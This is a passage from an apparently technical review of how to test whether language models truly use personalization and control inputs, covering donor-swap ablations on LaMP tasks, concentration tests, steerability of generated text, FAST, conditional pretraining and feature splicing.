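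The results by article also suggest that the model uses the history mainly for its topic. On the 850 test articles whose category appeared somewhere in the user's history, the history raised accuracy by 9.7 points compared with hiding it. On the other 755, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On the 183 articles whose category appeared in the similar donor's history but not in the user's own, the donor's history did better by 4.6 points. If the model were mainly using the history to learn about the person, a stranger's history shouldn't do better just because it covers the right topic.

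The model does more than count labels, however. The most common category in a user's six articles is the right answer only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than always naming the most common category in the whole test set.

News categorization is an extreme case because an article's topic nearly determines its category. Topic probably matters less in predicting how someone phrases a message.

### Users the model has never seen

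Earlier articles by all 323 users in the main test appear in LaMP's training data, so the model could have learned which categories each user tends to need and used the history only to recognise the user. To check this, Romanova and colleagues divided the users into two halves, trained three models on each half, and tested every model on both. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in accuracy points, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

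| Compared with | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Label-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, a random swap still reduces performance by 7.9 points, although their own histories may not help at all. A paper that reported only the random swap would present this drop as strong evidence of personalization.

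The results for new users don't rule out a small benefit, since the interval for similar donors extends to 2.2 points. Each model also trained on only half as many users, which may have made it worse at using histories in general. The study trained no model without histories on either half, so the only baseline is performance with the history hidden.

In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained models with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. These models reached 78.9% accuracy, close to the 79.4% of models trained and tested on users' real histories. Their accuracy fell to 76.1% when they were then given the real histories. Because each substitute history always accompanied the same user, the models may have learned to treat it as an identifier. They may also have learned something from its content, and the two possibilities can't be separated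 in this experiment.

A smaller trial on movie tagging, with 692 questions from new users, found no advantage in using the correct user's history. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 50.3% with a composite, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Comparing only the first and last conditions would credit personalization with a 4.9-point gain that almost any history would have provided. The trial used a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

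A similar donor's history can do worse than the user's own even when the model has had no chance to memorise the users. Romanova and colleagues gave the news histories as plain text to the same language model, without training it on the task. It scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. A closer match in subject can explain the 2.3-point gap between the user's own history and a similar user's, but recognition of the user can't.

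### Tasks with almost no difference

On four other LaMP tasks, even random donors made hardly any difference.

| Task | Measure | Own history | Hidden | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | Accuracy | 67.1% | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Predicting a product rating | Average error (lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| Writing a news headline | ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
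| Writing a paper's title | ROUGE-1 | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.501 |

These differences are about as large as those between training runs, so Romanova and colleagues didn't build matched donors for these tasks. They leave open whether the cause is the tasks, the measures or the way they trained the models. The histories probably contain something useful, because other studies of the same tasks find a benefit. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE are also crude enough to miss a change in style that would affect the loss.

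Most of the evidence for a topic effect comes from one news task, with six articles per user and one family of language models. LaMP has since replaced that task with movie tagging.

### Whether a few users receive most of the benefit

In the news task, the 10% of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total difference between own and random histories. The Gini coefficient of the effects was 0.76, on a scale where 0 means every user has an effect of the same size and a value close to 1 means a single user accounts for all of it. This could mean that personalization matters a great deal to a small minority of users.

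But each user had only about five test articles. If a swap had the same 10% chance of spoiling the answer to any article by any user, then with five articles each, 59% of users would show no effect. The other 41% would account for the whole effect, even though every user was equally likely to be affected.

Romanova and colleagues therefore compared the Gini coefficient with the values chance would produce under two assumptions. They simulated users who all respond alike by pooling the results for all articles and reassigning them at random, giving each user as many results as before. They simulated a swap with no effect by randomly choosing, for each article, whether to exchange its two results.

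| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.761 |
| All users respond alike | 0.758 |
| The swap has no effect | 0.791 |

The observed concentration would also appear if all users responded alike. The one sign of real differences is that effects varied more between users than they would have in that case (a standard deviation of 0.323 against 0.294). The variation exceeded the expected amount in all six runs, across two model sizes, but the p-value was below 0.05 in only three. Users probably do differ somewhat, but five articles per user are far too few to tell who benefits.

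The same check works for a permutation gap. The tester pools the differences in loss from all texts, randomly reassigns them so that each user gets as many as they had originally, and repeats this about two thousand times. The observed concentration must be well above the simulated ones to support a claim that a few users receive most of the benefit.

### Replacing single records

*Less Is Personal* found more that was specific to the user. It selects records from a user's history and gives them as text to a frozen language model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each record contains a situation and the user's response, such as an article and the headline the user wrote. Across six LaMP tasks, the study measured how much the selected records raised the average log-likelihood of the user's real output, compared with a prompt without history.

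To separate the effect of the person from that of the content, the experiment replaced a user's record with another person's that matched it in subject, relevance to the current request, length and date. The matching did not use the response.

| Records in the prompt | Gain per token |
|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 |
| Matched record from another user | 0.024 |
| Own records with the responses shuffled | 0.018 |
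| Random record from another user | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Even a stranger's whole profile helped slightly, probably because any example shows the model what kind of output the task requires. The user's own records added 0.029 over a random record and 0.017 over a matched one, so about 60% of the advantage remained after matching. In Romanova and colleagues' news task, only 9% remained after the strictest matching.

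The difference probably comes mainly from what the matching held constant. In the news task, the category is both the subject and the response, so a label-matched composite copies the user's past responses almost exactly. *Less Is Personal* let the responses differ, which is where a person's taste would show, since two people can write very different headlines for the same article.

*Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) supports this. Wu and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a small language model, with past examples that combined a situation from one source with a response from another. In headline writing, replacing strangers' headlines with the user's own raised ROUGE-L, another overlap score, from 0.144 to 0.155. Choosing past articles that were closer to the new one didn't help (0.153). Matching each response to its own situation was mostly unnecessary, except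 in predicting ratings, where a bare "4" means little without its review. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.041 to 0.018 for shuffled responses, although Wu and colleagues retrained the model for each condition, which would have let it adapt to mismatched pairs.

Which records are selected also matters. *Less Is Personal* trains its selector to prefer records that help more than matched records from other people, so the selected records should be unusually personal. Romanova and colleagues used the first six articles in each history. Log-likelihood also reflects small changes that don't alter the model's final choice of category.

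None of this shows that the 0.017 comes from the person alone. Only 87.5% of the selected records had suitable matches, and the study left out the rest. Records matched on general content may still differ in detail, and the paper says that it doesn't identify a causal effect of the user's identity. One check also gave a puzzling result. Reassigning the records' owners while keeping their contents should leave the prompt unchanged, but the gain fell to 0.011. Perhaps the new owners changed which records the method selected.

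Wu and colleagues also compared a user's own past items with relevant items from other people. Other people's items improved results on movie tagging and paper titles but worsened them on the other four tasks, and the user's own items did better on most tasks. However, they drew the other people's items from a random sample about as large as an average history. A chemist's own papers will usually include something closer to their next paper than such a sample would, so part of the advantage of a user's own items may again come from the topic.

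### When similar donors do the most harm

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) found the opposite order to the news study, as similar donors hurt performance more than dissimilar ones. Its data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model must pick the reply that changed the poster's mind. The swap replaces both the user's written profile and a small set of weights trained on that user's history.

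Zhang and colleagues ranked the other 40 users by how similar their posts were to the user's. In both models, results were best with the user's own profile and weights, worst with those of similar users, and in between with those of dissimilar users. They explain that two people who post about the same things may find different arguments convincing, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences. When the profile and weights come from a very different user, what the weights have learned has little to do with the post, and the model falls back on general knowledge.

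This is plausible, and it fits the news results better than it first appears. A donor with the same interests provides the right news categories, but shared interests don't reveal what would persuade the original user. A similar donor would then make a swap milder or harsher depending on whether the similarity extends to what the model has to predict.

The evidence is thin, though, with only 133 posts by 41 users. If the model's first choice is right about 20% of the time, the standard error on 133 posts is about 3.5 percentage points, and averaging ten runs on the same posts doesn't reduce that part of the uncertainty. With so few users, even the most similar one may not be very similar. The order of the donors could easily change with another sample. Each donor also brings different weights, so the study compares different models rather than one fixed model.

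### A large swap effect with no benefit at all

In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how badly a swap can mislead when the control input is a learned identifier. They studied six designs for video recommendation systems that learn, for each user, how much weight to give to a video's images, sound and text. They compared these with a system that uses the same weights for everyone.

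They shuffled the weights only among users who were about equally active, so that the swap wouldn't also exchange heavy users for occasional ones. They did this after training, because with a fixed shuffle during training, the system would only have learned each user under another user's identifier.

In one data set of 27,285 users, a design that computes the weights from the user's learned vector lost 4.64 percentage points of accuracy after the shuffle, more than the 3.61 points that the videos' content had added to the shared-weight system. The design depended heavily on personal weights, yet even with every user's own weights in place, it was 0.69 points less accurate than the shared-weight system.

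This seems to happen because the same vector also stores which videos the user likes. When Zheng and colleagues computed the weights from a separate vector instead, the effect of the shuffle fell from 4.64 to 0.02 points. In a second data set, the same change reduced it only from 1.20 to 0.43, so the shared vector isn't the whole explanation. They tested their own versions of these designs rather than the original systems.

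Zheng and colleagues also checked whether their tests could detect a preference if one existed. They assigned each user an artificial preference for images, sound or text, made it stronger in four steps, and tried to recover it from the learned weights. Their score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose with each step, from 0.57 to 0.89 in one data set and from 0.64 to 1.00 in another. They conclude that the real data contain no useful preference of this kind, which goes slightly too far because a preference weaker than the weakest artificial one could have escaped detection.

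A tester could check whether the method detects personal habits by giving some users an artificial one, such as writing "whilst" for "while" in a fixed share of their texts, and training a model on the altered data. The habit is unrelated to topic, so swapping identifiers should produce a gap even when the donors write about similar topics. If the test misses a habit as strong as the ones it is meant to detect, a gap near zero for the real users doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about them.

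## From perplexity to control over generated text

A permutation gap well above zero is a good sign that the model can be steered, but it does not reliably predict how often generated text will have the requested attribute. The gap comes from scoring human text, whereas during generation the model continues from its own output, often in response to a request that is rare in the training data.

### Equal gaps and unequal control

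Suppose a corpus consists of one-word reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". Half the reviews are the neutral word "long". The rest are "good" or "bad", and 80% of those match their label. Two models have learned this 80% rate, but both misjudge how common neutral reviews are. Given the label "positive", model A assigns probabilities of 0.64 to "good", 0.16 to "bad" and 0.20 to "long". Model B assigns them 0.16, 0.04 and 0.80. Given "negative", each model swaps its probabilities for "good" and "bad".

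| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched loss (nats) | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Shuffled loss (nats) | 1.374 | 1.374 |
| Permutation gap (nats) | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| "Good" on a positive request, word drawn at random | 64% | 16% |
| "Good" on a negative request, word drawn at random | 16% | 4% |
| "Good" on a positive request, likeliest word always chosen | 100% | 0% |

The gap depends on the ratio between a word's probability under the right label and its probability under the wrong one. For "good" and "bad", that ratio is 4 to 1 in both models. Success on a request depends on the word's probability under the right label, which is four times as high in model A as in model B. The matched loss is also the same for both models, because model A's shortage of neutral reviews raises the loss exactly as much as model B's excess does. Success also depends on how words are chosen. As the last row shows,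 when a program always picks the most likely word, model A's output matches every request and model B's matches none.

Real models can also become much better at prediction without producing more recognisable output. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained language models to imitate participants in appeal court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. In one version, each utterance began with tags for what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. They tested the output by training a classifier on real transcripts to identify the speaker, then counting how often it attributed a generated utterance to the intended person.

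| Model family, after training on the transcripts | Perplexity without tags | Perplexity with tags | Correct speaker without tags | Correct speaker with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 13.52 | 8.23 | 23% | 20% |
| LLaMA | 8.52 | 5.93 | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen | 8.51 | 5.69 | 31% | 33% |

The tags lowered the loss by 0.36 to 0.50 nats per token, a large improvement, but attribution hardly changed. The standard errors on attribution are 8 to 14 percentage points, so the small differences in the table are too small to be meaningful. The loss probably fell without a change in attribution because a tag for proposing a motion, for example, makes "I move that" easier to predict whoever is speaking. The tags also carry information about the words the model has to predict, because GPT-5 assigned them after reading the utterances.

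Perplexity and attribution did both improve when Merrill and Srivastava trained the models on the transcripts without tags. Qwen's perplexity fell from 19.27 to 8.51 and its attribution rose from 15% to 31%, and the other two families also improved on both measures. The transcripts show how each person talks, while the tags mostly do not. If a model takes both speakers and tags as input, a tester should therefore shuffle them separately, because a large gap for the tags is not evidence that the model can imitate anyone.

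### Generation from the model's own words

When a tester scores a human review, the model predicts each word from the words the reviewer wrote before it, even if the model would have chosen different ones. During generation, the model's own choices become the prefix, so the control input can have more influence than the perplexity gap indicates.

For example, the earlier model trained on a corpus with a tenth of its labels wrong has a gap of only 0.011 nats per word over 100-word reviews, a rise in perplexity of about 1%. Yet when the model generates long reviews itself, 90% of them are mostly positive under the label "positive", compared with 10% under "negative". The label has most of its direct effect on the first few words, and the rest of the review then tends to follow their tone. A tester who looked only at the average gap could easily dismiss an input that determines the tone of nearly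 every review.

The same mechanism works against a user who supplies an opening that conflicts with the request. In this corpus, the label "positive" makes the odds of a positive review 9 to 1, and each negative word in the opening divides those odds by 4. After $k$ negative words, the odds of a mostly positive continuation are

$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k$$

| Negative words in the prompt | Positive continuations, label "positive" | Positive continuations, label "negative" |
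|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.2% |

Three contrary words are enough to override the label. A model trained only on correct labels would still write a positive continuation almost every time, because it never learned that labels can be wrong. Its gap is 0.416 nats per word, nearly forty times the first model's. The two models' success rates differ by about ten percentage points without an opening and by almost ninety after three contrary words. Neither a single success rate nor a single gap would show this difference.

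Training on accurate text can also make a model depend on information that it can't reproduce for itself. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a small network (13.2 million parameters) that imitates language-model agents trading in a simulated stock market but is not itself a language model. A separate encoder turns the agents' written analyses and reasons into vectors, which the network uses to predict whether an agent will buy or sell. The network also produces its own vectors, which serve as its history when it runs without the agents.

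As a control, Niu and colleagues replaced each vector in an agent's history with one from another agent on the same date and in the same round. They did this in both training and testing, so the result is a shuffle-trained control, not a permutation gap. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on buying and on selling.

| History used in training and testing | One step ahead, from recorded text | Run on its own outputs |
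|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 83.1% | 77.8% |
| Shuffled within each date | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| The same constant vector for everyone | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| None | 78.5% | 75.5% |

With shuffled histories, the network did 4.54 percentage points worse when predicting one step ahead but 0.45 points better when running on its own outputs. The second difference is small enough to be noise. Even so, someone who tested only one-step prediction would have wrongly expected the agents' real histories to help when the network ran on its own outputs.

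The trained network did depend strongly on the content of its inputs. Giving it vectors from an agent who had made the opposite decision changed 64.7% of its decisions, compared with 12.8% when the donor had made the same decision. This swap, which leaves the network unchanged, is closer to a permutation ablation, but choosing donors who had made the opposite decision produces a larger effect than choosing them at random would.

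Niu and colleagues helped the network run on its own outputs by replacing a third to a half of the recorded history with the network's own vectors during training. Without this replacement, training on real histories was still 2.4 points better than training on shuffled ones when predicting one step ahead, but 4.0 points worse when the network ran on its own outputs. The network trained on real histories had probably learned to rely on accurate histories and then relied too much on its own less accurate ones, whereas the network trained on shuffled histories had learned not to rely on them. These last comparisons rest on one training run each, and the whole study uses one record of one simulator. Niu and colleagues describe the 4.54-point difference only as an association with training on meaningful histories, because in the one-step test every version still received the agent's real analysis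 for the current day.

### Requests that go against the content

Control inputs in real data usually suit the content they accompany. For example, articles on some subjects tend to have long headlines, so a model can learn to choose the length partly from the article instead of entirely from the length code. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, studied this with news articles coded "long" or "short" depending on whether the original headline exceeded 55 characters. A classifier that read only the article guessed the code correctly 73% of the time, while always guessing the more common code was correct 64% of the time.

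They then trained a model to write headlines from an article and a length code, and asked it for both lengths on every test article. The model wrote the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the original headline, and 64.1% of the time when it didn't. Testing only with the codes found in the data would have given 89.6%, but the lower figure matters just as much to a newspaper that needs a short headline for a phone screen.

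The two figures also show how much of the output the code controls. An article whose original headline was long gets another long one about 90% of the time when the code is set to long and about 36% of the time when it is set to short. These percentages assume that the rates are the same for both lengths, because Chai and colleagues report one average for the two. Changing the code moves the share by about 54 percentage points, and much of the rest of the apparent success comes from the article.

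A permutation gap includes mismatched codes, so it gives some information about this kind of problem. But it measures only how unlikely the original long headline becomes under the code "short". The model could give that headline a very low probability and still write a different one that is just as long.

Chai and colleagues tried two remedies. One resamples the training data so that rare pairings of article and code appear more often, giving each example a weight of $1/p(a \mid x)$, where $p(a \mid x)$ is the estimated probability of its attribute $a$ given the article $x$. The other, FAST, has four steps:

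1. Train an ordinary model with control codes.
2. Use it to write a new output for each article under every code that the original output did not have.
3. Discard the outputs that lack the requested attribute.
4. Train again on the original and the remaining new examples together.

On a test set with equal numbers of long and short headlines, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.0% with resampling and to 82.5% with FAST. Word overlap with the reference headlines hardly changed, so measuring only text quality would not have revealed the improvement. Without step 3, accuracy fell to about 73%, lower than the original model's, because many of the new headlines had the wrong length for their code and trained the model to ignore the code.

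FAST assumes that every attribute is possible for every text. This assumption is reasonable for headline length, but Chai and colleagues point out that it fails for some sentences in summaries of peer reviews. If a paper's authors never replied to their reviewers, a model prompted to describe the reply can do so only by making one up.

### Testing the generated text directly

Measuring steerability requires a companion to the permutation ablation:

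1. Choose a set of held-out prompts, including some that lean towards the attribute, some that lean against it and some that are neutral.
2. Generate several texts from each prompt under every value of the control input. Keep the model, the prompt, the length limit and the method of choosing words the same.
3. Hide the control inputs and score each text for the attribute.
4. For each prompt, subtract the share of texts with the attribute under the other value from the share under the requested value.
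5. Average these differences for each kind of prompt, and report fluency and relevance beside them.

For a binary attribute, step 4 gives

$$\text{steering effect} = P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{prompt}, c) - P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{prompt}, c')$$

where $c$ requests the attribute and $c'$ requests its opposite. A model that ignores its control input has an expected effect of zero, however common the attribute is. A bootstrap of this effect should resample whole prompts.

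The score in step 3 must not come from the source of the control labels. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the training reviews and tends to count any review with an exclamation mark as positive. A model trained on those labels will learn to add exclamation marks when asked for a positive review. The same classifier will then count its output as positive, so the control will appear to work. Human raters, a classifier trained on other data, or a direct measurement can avoid this problem. Xiao, for example, ran the generated design programs and measured the resulting solids.

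Chai and colleagues' work on search advertisements shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. The same classifier sorted the training advertisements into nine types of appeal, such as price or location, and scored the generated ones. Five professional judges then sorted generated advertisements into the same nine types.

| Training method | Requested type, by classifier | Requested type, by human judges |
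|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control codes | 68.1% | 52.1% |
| Resampling | 70.1% | 51.7% |
| FAST | 80.5% | 58.4% |

FAST improved control by 12.4 percentage points when scored by the classifier, about twice the 6.3 points found by the judges. FAST uses the same classifier to decide which generated examples to keep, so some of the larger gain probably comes from fitting the classifier's mistakes. The judges may also have made mistakes, since an advertisement can fit more than one type, for example by mentioning both a price and a location. Still, FAST improved control under both scoring methods, while the small gain from resampling appeared only with the classifier.

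An independent scorer that makes random errors also shrinks the measured effect. If it correctly classifies 85% of texts that have the attribute and 85% of texts that lack it, the measured difference is 0.7 times the true difference (0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.7). A true effect of 54 points would then be measured as about 38. Researchers can correct for this by checking the scorer against a few hundred human ratings of generated text.

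User preferences may not have a single attribute to count, but a tester can still check whether the output suits the intended user better than someone else. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, does this for toxic language. The language model is frozen. At each step, the Detoxify classifier lowers the probability of words that would add to toxicity, with separate weights for six categories such as insults, threats and profanity. The weights come from each user's past ratings, and a different classifier, Google's Perspective API, scores the finished responses.

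Coroi used cosine similarity to compare the pattern of reductions in the six categories with the user's weights. The median over 137 cases was 0.845 with the user's own weights and 0.765 with those of a randomly chosen other user (p = 0.0097). Most of the agreement would therefore have appeared with any user's weights, because the toxic responses mainly contained the same few categories. Reporting only the 0.845 would have greatly overstated how personal the control is.

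Coroi's control pairs existing responses with other users' weights and shows that the responses fit their own users slightly better. The companion test would regenerate each response with a donor's weights. If the weights steer the model, the reductions should move towards the categories that matter to the donor.

### Training a model to rely on its control input

Some researchers build control in during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways to make a model avoid undesirable output such as offensive comments, personal information and poor code. It recommends conditional training, which teaches the model to predict text given a score for how well that text meets human preferences. The method puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending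 on whether its score reaches a threshold (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). To generate text, the user starts with the "good" marker. In the tasks on offensive comments and personal information, the program also prevents the model from writing any markers itself.

Korbak and colleagues found that, of the methods they tried, this one gave the best trade-off between matching human preferences and keeping general ability. *Aligning language models with human preferences* says the remaining loss of ability may arise because ordinary text without markers is unfamiliar to the model. Blank inputs have the same problem.

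A permutation ablation of such a model would swap markers between sentences. If most sentences were good, many would keep the same marker, so the result would need the correction for unchanged labels. To test generated text, the tester has to generate under both markers or compare the model with one trained without them. In either case, the tester has to score the results with something other than the reward model that assigned the markers.

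Castillo and colleagues extend this approach from two markers to hundreds of features. They splice documents by swapping their continuations at 15% of segment boundaries, which, according to their Proposition 1, increases the penalty for ignoring the features. At these boundaries the model also learns which features the original continuation had but the new one lacks. In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing increased steerability by 12.2% at the strongest setting without changing fluency. It appeared to make ordinary models without a control channel slightly harder to steer, so the benefit seems to depend on having that channel.

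At this scale, they mainly compare their model with an ordinary language model of nearly the same size, 399 million parameters against 412 million, trained on the same data with the same recipe. For each of 100 concepts, each model answered ten instructions unrelated to the concept and had to include the concept in its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. Each row shows the strength that produced the most of the concept.

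| Method of control | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control channel, features taken from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Control channel, features predicted from a one-sentence description | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary model, small set of weights trained for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary model, request in the prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary model, concept vector added to its internal state | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

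The control channel put far more of the concept into the text than prompting or extra training did, with a modest loss of fluency and instruction-following. Adding a vector to the ordinary model's internal state produced almost as much of the concept, but made the answers nearly gibberish. A tester who scored only the concept would have rated the two methods almost equally. The comparison supports the design as a whole, but the effect of splicing is better evidence of what added reliance contributes.

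The language model that rated the answers had also written the examples behind the features, so the scorer was not fully independent of the controls. However, the weights trained for each concept used the same examples, so this is unlikely to explain their much lower score. The control also came with a loss of ability. On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning, coding and spelling, where random guessing scores 0, the steerable model reached 0.15 and the ordinary one 0.22.

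A high rating for the concept doesn't mean that the answer is any good. Asked why Kobe beef is expensive and steered towards loans and mortgages, the 3-billion-parameter model compared the price to the balance on a high-interest corporate loan, and added that the beef typically comes from Argentina. (It comes from Japan.)

An input to the same model can also have a strong effect in the wrong direction. Castillo and colleagues tried to steer the model away from a concept. Reversing the features that normally promote the concept worked well, but describing in words what the model should avoid produced more of it, apparently because the description still activated the related features. The output depended on the control input in both cases, but only reversing the features changed it as intended.
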